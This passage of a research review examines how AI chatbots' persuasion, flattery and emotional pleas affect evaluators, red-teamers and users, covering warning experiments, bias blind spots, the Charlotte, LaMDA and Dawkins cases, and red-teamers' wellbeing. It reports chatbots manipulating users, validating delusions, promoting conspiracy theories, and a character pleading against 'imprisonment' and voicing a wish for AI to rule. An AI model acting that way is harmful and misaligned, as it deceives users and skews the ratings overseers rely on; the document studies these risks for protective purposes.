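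The warning might also work differently against another model. Orchinik and Rand did not test a Claude model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### A lesson in how models work

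Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to technical understanding in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They built LLMimic, an interactive lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next piece of text, then answer questions by imitating example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers according to what a reward model prefers. An on-screen score rises or falls with each choice.

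The researchers randomly assigned 141 American adults to this lesson and 133 to a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another had no particular cause and tried to get money by any means. The third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" hotels. Participants knew that no real money would change hands, but the researchers asked them to behave as if it would.

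People counted as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel. The lesson lowered the odds of this by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the number of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. Among those who had watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot with no cause, which is odds of 0.48. Cutting those odds by 42% would give 0.28, or about 22% of people. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

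Almost none of the lesson's effect on persuasion came from an increase in measured AI literacy. Fan and colleagues estimated that the lesson clearly increased AI literacy, with a standardised effect of 0.27. But the link from AI literacy to persuasion was −0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.01. Trust in AI didn't explain the lesson's effect either, since trust fell by a similar amount in both groups.

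However, people rated their own AI literacy. The lesson might have taught them something useful that the questionnaire didn't measure, or it might have made them more confident without making them harder to persuade. The result is good evidence that feeling knowledgeable about AI didn't protect people, but weaker evidence about the effect of actual knowledge.

Existing expertise didn't predict resistance either. Each step up in self-reported AI expertise went with about 10% lower odds of being persuaded, but the confidence interval ranged from 33% lower to 20% higher. How much people had used AI made practically no difference. People who reported more experience of persuasion were more likely to give in, although the study doesn't establish why. The participants were members of the public, and probably few could have built a language model, so these figures don't rule out an advantage for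 professional engineers.

Besides explaining how models are trained, the lesson taught persuasion tactics. Its examples of training data included manipulative messages. When players imitated example answers, they produced persuasive messages about losing weight, using credibility and logic. The final stage showed how models use emotional appeals and tailor a message to its reader. Someone who did better afterwards may have benefited from learning how training works, from learning to recognise those tactics, or from the reminder that chatbots use them. Separating these effects would require at least one group that learned only about training and another that learned only about persuasion.

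The hotel results offer some evidence that people learned to notice persuasion. People who took the lesson rated the hotel chatbot as more persuasive than the video group did (5.2 versus 4.4 out of 7), yet tended to choose its promoted hotel less often. They also rated it as more truthful, so they don't seem to have dismissed what it said as false.

The people who took the lesson may have resisted too widely, though, since persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. Fan and colleagues see a hint of discernment in how much people gave. Among those who agreed to pay, the lesson group gave more to the charity than the video group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But that comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the money was imaginary.

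### Knowing only that AI wrote it

Every annotator knows that a chatbot is a machine. Labelling experiments test whether that knowledge alone makes people harder to persuade, and mostly it doesn't. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They also cite work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues to support the point that labelled messages can still persuade. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies in which the researchers told every participant that they were talking to an AI, and the chatbots still changed people's views. Cheng's labelling experiment on sycophantic advice had a similar result.

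An AI label can even make people more receptive to a message. The Stanford Graduate School of Business article *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to the opposing side's position when they thought the message came from AI. They were also more willing to share counterarguments and look for more information about them. This may be because people expect a political opponent, but not a machine, to have an agenda, much as Mishra's participants took a computer's praise at face value.

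The contrast with the warning experiments makes sense if people need to know what a speaker wants. "An AI wrote this" doesn't tell them that, but "This AI may be trying to change your mind" does, and it halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. The evidence is therefore strongest for knowing an AI's intent, while LLMimic can't show whether knowing how an AI works adds anything. Even so, Fan and colleagues report that persuasion has sometimes persisted when a label said that the text might be biased.

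People can also learn the facts after the conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Participants whose model was told to promote the theory came to believe it more, and they gave their model higher ratings for being informative and collaborative than other participants gave a model that argued against the theory. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

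A correction would help an evaluator only if it came before they rated the model. Otherwise the high rating for the misleading model would already be in the training data. Correcting a claim also requires someone to know the truth, which is possible for a conspiracy theory but not, at present, for a model's claim that it suffers.

### From paid participants to evaluators

None of these experiments set out to test professional evaluators. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but they recruited their participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Fan also recruited there, and Orchinik and Rand used a similar service. People who do small paid tasks online are much more like annotators, or the crowdworkers who red-teamed Anthropic's early chatbot, than like a safety tester who has spent years studying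 neural networks.

Evaluators might gain less from a warning than the public does, because many have already heard it. Red-teamers, for example, already work on the assumption that the model may misbehave. A warning that works by telling people something new would add little for them, since they may already have the protection it offers. But even a specialist could benefit if warnings work by bringing a known risk to mind at the right moment. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, though many participants in Festor's experiment could not recall their instructions, which gives some reason to take the second seriously.

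These studies also mostly tested a different kind of persuasion from emotional manipulation. Most of the models argued about politics, and Hackenburg's results suggest that such arguments succeed largely by supplying a lot of information. A warning that a model may present one side of an issue is well suited to those arguments, but it doesn't obviously help an annotator with a compliment, because a compliment has no missing side to look for. The emotional half of the housing experiment is the closest test, though its subject was still housing.

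Even if a warning halved the effect of flattery on ratings, it might not halve the flattery in the finished model, because heavy selection can magnify whatever bias remains. The warning would also have to keep working over time. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning immediately before a conversation that could be as short as three exchanges, whereas a tester may hear a similar warning during training and then talk to the same model for weeks.

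## Confident experts in long conversations

Someone who knows how language models work may think warnings about emotional manipulation don't apply to them, and may take fewer precautions as a result. Psychologists have studied this kind of confidence mostly outside AI, in students, scientists and forensic examiners. The evidence about technically informed people and chatbots comes largely from people's accounts of their own experience.

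### Seeing bias in other people

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. In one of their studies, students rated their own qualities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Most still insisted their own ratings were accurate. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias. Bias rarely leaves signs that a person can notice, so they find none and conclude they are being fair. An annotator who asks themselves whether a compliment affected their rating is looking inward in the same way.

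In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether clever people have a smaller bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see oneself as less prone to errors of judgement than other people. In the first of two studies, 482 undergraduates read about well-known errors, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and rated how prone they and the average student were to each. The gap between the two ratings measured the blind spot. Students who did better on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking tended to have larger blind spots.

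A clever student who claims to be less biased than average could be right, so West and colleagues also tested how often students made these errors. Students' error rates were mostly unrelated to their cognitive ability or the size of their blind spot. The link between ability and the blind spot may not be reliable, though, because in 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found that the blind spot was largely separate from intelligence. They also found that people with a large blind spot gained less from training designed to reduce bias.

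Forensic examiners are more like AI evaluators, because they judge evidence within their own field. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive bias and blindness*, surveyed 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries. The examiners considered their own judgements nearly infallible. Many thought bias affected other fields or examiners but not their own field or themselves. Most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower. Fewer than half supported blind testing, in which examiners don't see information that could sway them.

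The experts' confidence seems misplaced. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Their expertise didn't stop irrelevant information from affecting their judgements.

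Learning about bias may make people worry about it more. *Cognitive bias* describes a companion survey of 1,099 mental health professionals who assess people for the courts. Those trained about bias were more likely to see it as a concern, though people already worried about bias may have been more likely to seek training. Still, more respondents saw bias in their colleagues' judgements than in their own, and most believed that willpower could reduce it.

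Seniority doesn't seem to help experts recognize their own biases. In a survey of ecologists, *Biases in ecological research* found that respondents thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Scientists in richer and poorer countries differed considerably in how much they knew about biases, yet the gap was about the same size in both groups. The survey can't rule out that senior scientists have learned to run better studies. But if the pattern holds in AI, the people with the most authority over a launch may be the least inclined to doubt their own impressions.

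### Learning from being fooled

In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tried to make students harder to deceive by teaching them to distinguish advertisements that used a real expert from those that used a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. After the lesson, the students found the fake experts less persuasive and the real ones more persuasive, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. The later experiments on chatbot warnings did not distinguish between these two effects.

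In their third study, Sagarin and colleagues compared two ways of telling students that they were vulnerable. Some students read a statement saying so. Others first said how convincing they found an advertisement, and then learned that if it had convinced them at all, a fake expert had fooled them. The second method produced the strongest resistance, and the plain statement did much less. The researchers concluded that people need to recognise both that a message is unfairly manipulative and that it could work on them personally. They called people's belief that it couldn't work on them an "illusion of invulnerability".

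A lecture on flattery may help an engineer who evaluates AI as little as the plain statement helped Sagarin's students. The engineer would find it harder to dismiss a pair of their own ratings that differed only because one answer had complimented them. Nobody seems to have tried Sagarin's method with AI evaluators, and specialists who spend weeks with one model differ from students looking at advertisements.

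### Knowing about AI and overestimating oneself

Two recent studies suggest that people who know more about AI also overestimate themselves more. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people judged videos that might have been made with generative AI. The study measured overconfidence in three ways: whether people overestimated their score, overestimated how they did compared with others, or were too certain of their answers. People who reported higher AI literacy did better at the task but were also more overconfident. An increase of one standard deviation in AI literacy went with an increase of 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations in overconfidence, depending on the measure. Heavier use of generative AI was also linked to greater overconfidence, but more weakly, at 0.11 to 0.16.

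Some of the link between AI literacy and confidence may be an artefact of self-reporting. People who rate their own abilities generously would report both high AI literacy and high scores on the video task, even if knowledge of AI had no effect on confidence. A study that tested people's knowledge of AI would help to settle this.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues found a similar pattern in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026). In their first study, 246 people used an AI model to help solve 20 logic problems from an American law school entrance test. They scored about three points higher than people who usually take the test, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less accurate about how well they had done.

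The two studies suggest that an evaluator's confidence is a poor guide to how well they are protected. Neither involved flattery or pleading, so they don't show that knowledge makes anyone easier to manipulate. In Fan's experiment, feeling more knowledgeable about AI also didn't explain people's resistance.

### An engineer and a character called Charlotte

In January 2023 a software engineer who uses the name "blaked" described online how he had become attached to a chatbot over several days. He had worked in technology for more than a decade, had studied AI safety for a few years, and believed advanced AI was the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He understood how language models worked and had dismissed them as "stupid autocompletes". When Google fired Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he said a company chatbot was sentient, blaked assumed that no engineer who knew how it worked would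 have had such an idea.

He started to change his mind when a model surprised him with a clever answer. He then went to Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and created one named Charlotte. His one line of instructions described Charlotte as an AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) that offered the "ultimate" girlfriend experience. He expected shallow flirting, but the conversation turned to philosophy, and the model answered his sarcasm with sarcasm. It never got tired or had to leave. He talked to it for hours without a break, and soon felt he enjoyed its company more than that of 99% of people.

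For a time, he felt he was talking to a person while still thinking of the model as autocomplete. He resolved the conflict by reasoning that Charlotte was a character running on the AI, rather than the AI itself. He argued that a human personality is also a kind of character, a story that the brain's neurons continually produce. In his view, he and Charlotte both exist at the level of stories, though neither exists at the level of atoms or bits. After that, he wrote, understanding the mechanics "didn't matter one bit".

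The argument depends on technical knowledge because it starts from the difference between a model and the characters it can produce. Some philosophers would accept parts of it, but at most it shows that a mind could run on a computer, not that this program had one. It would also apply equally well to any character in any program. He found the argument after he had become attached, when he needed to reconcile what he felt with what he knew. He then explained away the evidence against it, crediting good replies to Charlotte's personality, blaming bad ones on a clumsy early design, and generating a new reply when one made no sense.

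Charlotte, the character the model was playing, then asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, and asked again when he avoided the question. He said he had no access to the model's code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and felt guilty about it afterwards.

His expertise then let him act on his guilt. He planned to study language models more seriously, find a design with a better memory, and train a model on his saved conversations to bring Charlotte back. He imagined putting her personality in charge of a future AGI, hoping she would be too fond of him to destroy the world. A friend later pointed out that training a model on those conversations would have taught it his psychological weaknesses. Someone with no technical background might have felt just as guilty but could hardly have made such a plan.

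His infatuation ended by accident when he restarted the conversation with the same instructions and asked how Charlotte felt. The model replied that she had found a powerful way to manipulate human minds, and soon added that she wanted AI to rule the world. He recognised this as a familiar science fiction plot, but it still shocked him enough to break the attachment. His knowledge of how the model worked hadn't changed.

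He didn't use what he knew to test the model until then. He asked Charlotte for the two prime factors of a four-digit number to show her that she wasn't an AGI, and the answer was obviously wrong. He could have asked the same question on the first day. The model then wrote that people often fall in love with an idea of a perfect partner, and this helped him step back, so even at the end he relied partly on the chatbot to talk him out of his attachment to it.

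He was also depressed after a bad year and had just come out of a relationship. He warned readers not to dismiss the story for that reason, but one account isn't enough to separate the effects of loneliness from those of a persuasive model. The case shows that understanding how language models work doesn't guarantee protection, but not how often that understanding fails to protect people, because those who talk to a chatbot for a week and feel nothing rarely write about it.

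### A tester and a biologist

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, volunteered in 2021 to test whether LaMDA, the company's chatbot system, produced discriminatory or hateful language. The conversations moved on to rights and personhood, and he came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. In June 2022 he published an interview with LaMDA, edited together from several sessions. Google said that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. It dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

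Lemoine knew much more about software than most users, and he knew LaMDA was a language system trained on human writing. But he had no way to check whether it felt anything, because there is no agreed test. He said his opinion about LaMDA's sentience came from his religious beliefs, so an explanation of how the system generated text was unlikely to refute it. He also asked LaMDA leading questions. Early in the interview, he told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Because LaMDA was trained to continue conversations plausibly, it was likely to agree.

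Richard Dawkins, whose expertise is in evolutionary biology, published two essays in May 2026 about his conversations with Claude. Gleick quotes and criticises them in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, and it said it didn't know whether it had an inner life. He then gave it a novel he was writing. He found its response so subtle and sensitive that he exclaimed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

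Dawkins renamed the chatbot Claudia and wrote that he kept any doubts about its consciousness to himself, for fear of hurting its feelings. Gleick grants that Dawkins follows the philosophy of consciousness and knew he was uploading text to a company's servers. But nothing in the quoted passages suggests that Dawkins considered how training shapes what a model writes about itself. Anthropic traced similar self-reflections in Claude Mythos Preview largely to the model's training.

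Dawkins's case is therefore weaker evidence about technical understanding than the other two, and more useful as evidence about when he reached his conclusion. Claude's response to his own novel settled the matter for him, whereas its statement that it didn't know did not. Dawkins didn't publish the response, but Gleick suspects it was full of praise. An author can easily mistake pleasure at a perceptive reader for evidence about the reader's inner life. Dawkins may also have been partly joking, since he admits to having suspicions.

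### How a conversation builds on itself

All three men talked to a chatbot at length, and their conversations moved toward their interests. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of the researchers treat patients in British mental health clinics, where they have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

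When a user expresses a belief, a sycophantic model tends to validate it, and the user takes the model's fluent, confident reply as outside confirmation. The user then expresses the belief more strongly, which makes another supportive reply more likely because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. In a 2025 preprint, Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one". They add that models can pick up very small signals about a user, such as the difference between "thanks" and "thanks!"

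Dohnány and colleagues tested the process in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia who was worried about an event at work. Another played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. Paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa. Since both sides were language models, the results show how a chatbot can adapt to a person's fears but not how a real person would react. The researchers say much of their account is speculative and that nobody knows how common the process is.

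A simple equation shows why the length of a conversation could matter. Let s be the strength of a user's conviction that the chatbot cares about them. Suppose that the model reflects a share m of that conviction in its reply, that the user's conviction rises by r for each unit of support, and that a share f of it fades between turns. Then

s after the next turn = s × (1 + m × r − f)

These quantities are invented for illustration. If m is 0.5, r is 0.2 and f is 0.05, the conviction grows by 5% per turn. After ten turns it is about 1.6 times as strong as at the start, and after 50 turns about 11 times. A real person's conviction couldn't keep growing like this for long, but the example shows how a ten-turn test could miss most of the effect.

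In this model, halving the user's responsiveness stops the growth, because m × r then equals f. But under heavy selection on ratings, a less susceptible rater still passes on much of the bias. If a warning halved persuasion, it might therefore protect a tester in a long conversation more than a reward model trained on thousands of ratings. A pause between sessions would also help, because the conviction would have time to fade.

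But attachment may not be the main way chatbots influence people. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people easier to sway. They cite a 2025 study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming, in which people's beliefs on general knowledge questions shifted more when they considered the chatbot intelligent. Whether they considered it conscious was a weaker predictor of the shift. An engineer who is sure that a model feels nothing could still defer to it because it is clever, which is what first impressed blaked.

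The same paper recommends teaching the public how chatbots work and encouraging patients to see them as role-playing systems rather than people. This is sensible advice for someone who has never heard it, but blaked already knew that Charlotte was a role the model was playing, and he used that fact to argue that she was a person.

### Conversing and probing

Some readers of blaked's account thought his behaviour explained more than his knowledge did. One commenter told him he had treated the model, Charlotte, like someone he was courting, changing the subject or letting it pass whenever it said something slightly odd. The commenter then asked Charlotte how to bring a dead cow back to life, and it recommended a necromancer, which a sensible person would do only as a joke.

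Another commenter told him he hadn't made a mistake, since he already knew he was talking to an AI and wanted a romantic experience. On this view, he had deceived himself on purpose. He agreed that this captured what he had struggled to express, but added that the conversation had affected him far more than he expected.

If these commenters are right, a person's purpose in using a model may matter more than their knowledge of it. Technical knowledge helps people ask good questions when they are probing a model for mistakes, but they have no reason to ask those questions when they are conversing with it. In conversation, they overlook mistakes and fill in missing meaning, as they do with friends. Lemoine began by testing LaMDA for offensive language and ended by interviewing it about its soul, though his technical knowledge had not changed.

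Nobody has properly tested this explanation. An experiment could recruit engineers and people without technical training, ask half of each group to get to know a model and the other half to find its faults, and then compare how attached they become and how they rate the model. For now the evidence is a few stories, and people may stop probing a chatbot because they are already falling for it.

Taking part in a conversation with a model may also affect people more than reading one. When blaked read Lemoine's published conversations with LaMDA, he saw nothing profound in them, and he thought other people would feel the same about his own conversations. The loop that Dohnány describes would explain this, because the model had adapted those replies to somebody else. An annotator who rates strangers' transcripts may therefore be safer than a tester who talks with the model, although vivid writing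 can move people who only read it.

A commenter who had spent hundreds of hours with language models said that the illusion weakens outside a chat window, in tools that show several possible continuations of the same text. A character might be lying in one continuation, and telling the truth or be of a different sex in another. Seeing them together shows there was no hidden fact about the character to discover. Annotators who compare two answers to the same question get a limited version of this view.

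Yet blaked had also seen alternative replies, and had even pasted some into the chat for Charlotte to comment on. He reasoned that he would have said something different himself if a loud noise had startled him. The commenter objected that a noise couldn't change blaked's whole past, and blaked answered that a person can love someone with amnesia. The commenter also admitted to feeling intense emotions towards simulated characters, despite knowing all this.

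Probing has its own emotional risks. Another commenter recalled a 2020 session in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to play a person being interviewed. He asked increasingly ridiculous questions to get funny answers, until the simulated person had a breakdown and started screaming. He felt the first signs of an anxiety attack, afraid he had tortured something sentient. He told the character it had all been a television prank and gave it every pleasure he could think of. He calmed down only after the character did.

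## What testing and labelling do to the people who do it

The commenter who panicked over GPT-3 had steered the interview, and much of his fear came from believing he had caused the breakdown. Red-teamers provoke models deliberately, for hours at a time, and often on much darker subjects. In the main studies of these workers, researchers have asked how they feel but have rarely checked how accurate their judgments are.

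### Playing the wrongdoer

Red-teamers help to make the material they judge, unlike content moderators, who remove abusive posts that other people made on social media. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a red-teamer may take on the persona of a harasser or a terrorist, invent a plan that such a person might use, and then judge how harmful the model's answer is. One red-teamer offered a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Some red-teamers prepare by studying how members of real hate groups behave.

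Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labor", a cycle of acting as a malicious user, anticipating the harm, drawing it out of the model, documenting it and starting again. They argue that taking part in something distressing affects people differently from watching it. American veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers account for how much violence they were exposed to. Actors who play traumatised characters sometimes have nightmares about what happened to the character. These are distant comparisons, since a red-teamer, unlike the veterans, has hurt nobody. For a closer one, Pendse and colleagues point to the virtual version of Milgram's experiment, which upset people even though they knew the victim was artificial.

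They also use the idea of moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame about doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code. Knowing how a model works may not help much with this. A red-teamer can take reassurance from knowing that nobody suffered during the conversation, but they still had to think like a racist, and may have been pleased when the trick worked. Their discomfort is about their own conduct and doesn't depend on a false belief about the machine.

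Pendse and colleagues list persistent guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (constant alertness to danger) among the symptoms that red-teamers report. Their evidence comes from a 2024 newspaper article by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong about their own red-teaming, and from a study by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, rather than from new interviews with red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues rely on the same study, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three papers, so the papers don't count as three independent findings.

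### The study behind the symptoms

Between June and August 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 for an hour each. They recruited participants through personal contacts, technology companies and the companies' suppliers. Many participants did more than one of these jobs. Nine of the people surveyed did red-teaming, four of them exclusively, and seven of the people interviewed did red-teaming, one of them exclusively.

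One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then shared what they had learned with the team. A survey respondent described the work as "scarring [their] brain for money". Two others kept going over their past choices after work, with intrusive thoughts and guilt. Another could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts in which children are in danger. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made it produce.

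On average, respondents reported milder effects. They rated their sleep between fair and good, although those who spent longer with the material tended to sleep worse. Their average rating for how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts was 2.56 on a seven-point scale, which the researchers describe as rare. Most respondents were moderators, so we can't tell from this average how often red-teamers have these symptoms. The red-teamers also typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful material, while most respondents spent 30 to 40.

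Zhang and colleagues later showed their findings to 14 workers in two workshops. The workers strongly agreed that generating or analysing harmful material causes psychological and physical symptoms. Moral injury was among the three findings they agreed with least. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the result is better evidence about moderators and annotators than about people who play the wrongdoer.

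### How common the distress is

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, by Ruth Spence and colleagues, reports on a larger, anonymous online survey of moderators. 213 moderators started the survey, and 188 completed its ten-question measure of psychological distress. Of those 188, only 6.9% scored in the healthy range, 53.0% scored above the level that separates people with clinical problems from those without, and 34.6% had moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues cite this survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators, but that figure is the share who scored anywhere outside the healthy range.

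Moderators who saw something distressing every day were worse off than those who saw it less than once a month. The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks and social media, so people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, the most distressed may already have left the job. The survey's figures also can't be applied to red-teamers, because the work is different. Moderators see images and videos of real victims, sometimes up to a thousand items in a shift, which is probably worse than reading a model's text, but they don't have to think up the abuse as red-teamers do.

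*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make chatbots behave badly. It reports that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. The only ratings it published, however, came from people doing another job, reading and labelling the finished conversations. Fifteen of these reviewers sent in 49 responses, scoring ten feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "ashamed" 0.24. The positive feelings were stronger but still modest, with "inspired" at 0.92 and "attentive" at 1.73.

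Ganguli and colleagues offer only a general statement, based on surveys and informal feedback, about the people who attacked the models. It may well be true, since the workers chose their own subjects, most conversations lasted no more than four turns, and anyone who disliked the task could stop taking it on. Zhang's interviewees included people whose job was to generate and sift through child endangerment and other extreme material. The two studies are compatible if the effect on workers depends mostly on choice and subject matter, though neither study tested that.

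People can also find the work both upsetting and worthwhile. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that many South Koreans stereotype as less able, and asked them to draw out those stereotypes from language models. The participants experienced stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a stronger sense of agency from helping to protect others from such harm. The study had no comparison group, so the questionnaires about stigma that participants answered before and after the task might have caused some of the stress. The researchers also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have fared worse.

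The effects of labelling alone are harder to assess, because 25 of the 36 data labellers Zhang surveyed also moderated content or red-teamed. None of these studies focused on people who write or rate dialogue for companion chatbots. That work may involve affection and dependence more than abuse, so the moderator figures are a poor guide to its effects. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies of reviewers' wellbeing and little agreement on what to measure.

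Employers can't infer much from how often staff ask for help. Nobody used the on-call therapists at the 2023 hacking conference, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people also avoid seeking help because of stigma or fear for their jobs. Everyone in Zhang's survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough to need it, and another said that such sessions weren't open to suppliers' staff.

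### Pleas from small models

Most of this distress comes from vile material, or from the tester's part in creating it, rather than from emotional pressure such as a plea. *Why White-Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird*, which the researcher Zygi Straznickas published in March 2025, describes a case closer to emotional pressure.

In several projects since late 2023, Straznickas had been testing how well the safety training of small models held up. The models often produced broken text, as expected, but Straznickas was surprised to find "stop", "please" and "don't want to" in it. In the latest case, the outputs appeared after Straznickas accidentally introduced a bug. A friend argued that models this small were too simple to be conscious. Straznickas thought the friend was almost certainly right, but was much less sure about a large model such as Claude 3.7.

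Accepting the argument didn't remove the feeling. Straznickas wrote that it "just doesn't feel good to be responsible for making models scream", and that it was a distraction from research. The account compares this to being a graduate student who hurts laboratory mice and grades their pain in a spreadsheet. Straznickas coped as such a student might, by keeping the feelings separate and thinking about the benefits of the work, and said this was going fine so far.

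Few evaluators could know more about what produced a plea than Straznickas, who had set up the tests, could inspect the training and knew about the programming mistake. But that knowledge does not settle whether a larger model could suffer. A commenter objected even to the reassurance about small models, pointing out that people believe animals can feel pain although their brains are much smaller than ours.

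Another commenter thought one output seemed like a plea partly because people read it selectively. The model repeated "please", but it also produced strings such as "Some. ; D. ; L. ;". The commenter argued that people notice "please" because a desperate person might write it, and skip the other strings because they mean nothing to them. "Some" is as much a word as "please", the commenter said, yet nobody wonders what the model felt when it wrote that.

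This check is useful because it doesn't require anyone to settle whether models are conscious. A tester who quotes only the pleas in a report will make the output look much more like a cry for help than it was, and colleagues who read the report won't see what is missing. But the argument works best on text that is mostly gibberish. The same commenter was more interested in an output where the model called itself an awful person, but still didn't think it showed suffering. Gemma's despairing replies to number puzzles were even more coherent, so a reader had less nonsense to skip.

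### From distress to verdict

Poor wellbeing doesn't by itself show that someone's judgement is biased. Some people may be distressed because they judged better and recognised a harm that others missed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, and they interpret this as expertise. To show that distress distorts verdicts, researchers would have to compare them with an independent standard. The moderator survey didn't measure accuracy, although it reports that employers can expect moderators to classify more than 95% of items correctly.

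Distress could still affect verdicts, for example by leading testers to avoid the subjects that upset them most. Anthropic allowed for this in its early project by encouraging workers to choose subjects within their own "risk tolerance" and letting reviewers preview and skip conversations. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common subjects, while child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common. Avoidance could explain this pattern, but so could a preference for easy subjects. Some workers reused a template that asked for insults about one group after another, probably because it let them finish more paid tasks. Either way, if few testers try a subject such as child abuse, a developer could learn little about how the model handles it, even if reviewers rate every conversation accurately.

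People can also avoid material by looking at it less closely. Pendse and colleagues describe moderators who shrink images or turn off the sound. One of Zhang's interviewees needed a black-and-white filter to do the job, while another viewed images unfiltered to understand the context. Testers who read text can't filter it this way, but they can skim it.

The evidence that distress makes people stop early is mixed. Some participants in the virtual Milgram study stopped, and the commenter who upset himself with GPT-3 abandoned his joke to comfort the character. But moderators who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed than those who didn't, and Spence and colleagues suggest that trouble disengaging from the work may be a symptom. Distress might therefore keep some testers working when they should rest. Distress might also determine who stays. Roughly 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers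 produced about 80% of the attacks, and they may have been the people who minded least or most wanted the money.

Going numb has the most direct support, though the evidence is still what workers say about themselves. One of Zhang's interviewees, who described whole days of reading toxic reports, said that becoming "hardened" to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), an earlier study by Spence's group, also found that moderators became desensitised. A numb annotator might rate a cruel answer as mild because it no longer stands out. Pendse and colleagues mention that some moderators have adopted the fringe beliefs they were reviewing, which would also change what they count as harmful.

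Numbness may also affect what people write down. When a commenter asked Straznickas for the version of the code that had produced the pleas, Straznickas hadn't kept it, because such outputs had become so familiar that this one "didn't strike me as worth recording". The output was an accidental by-product of another project, so the decision was reasonable. But if testers stop recording odd behaviour once it becomes familiar, the people who approve a launch won't hear about it.

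The same numbness could protect an evaluator from emotional pressure. Someone who has read hundreds of pleas may be less tempted to reward the next one. An employer may want testers to stay sensitive to harm but unmoved by pleading, and those aims may conflict. But one of Zhang's interviewees felt both hardened and hypersensitive, so becoming numb to some material evidently doesn't make a person numb to everything.

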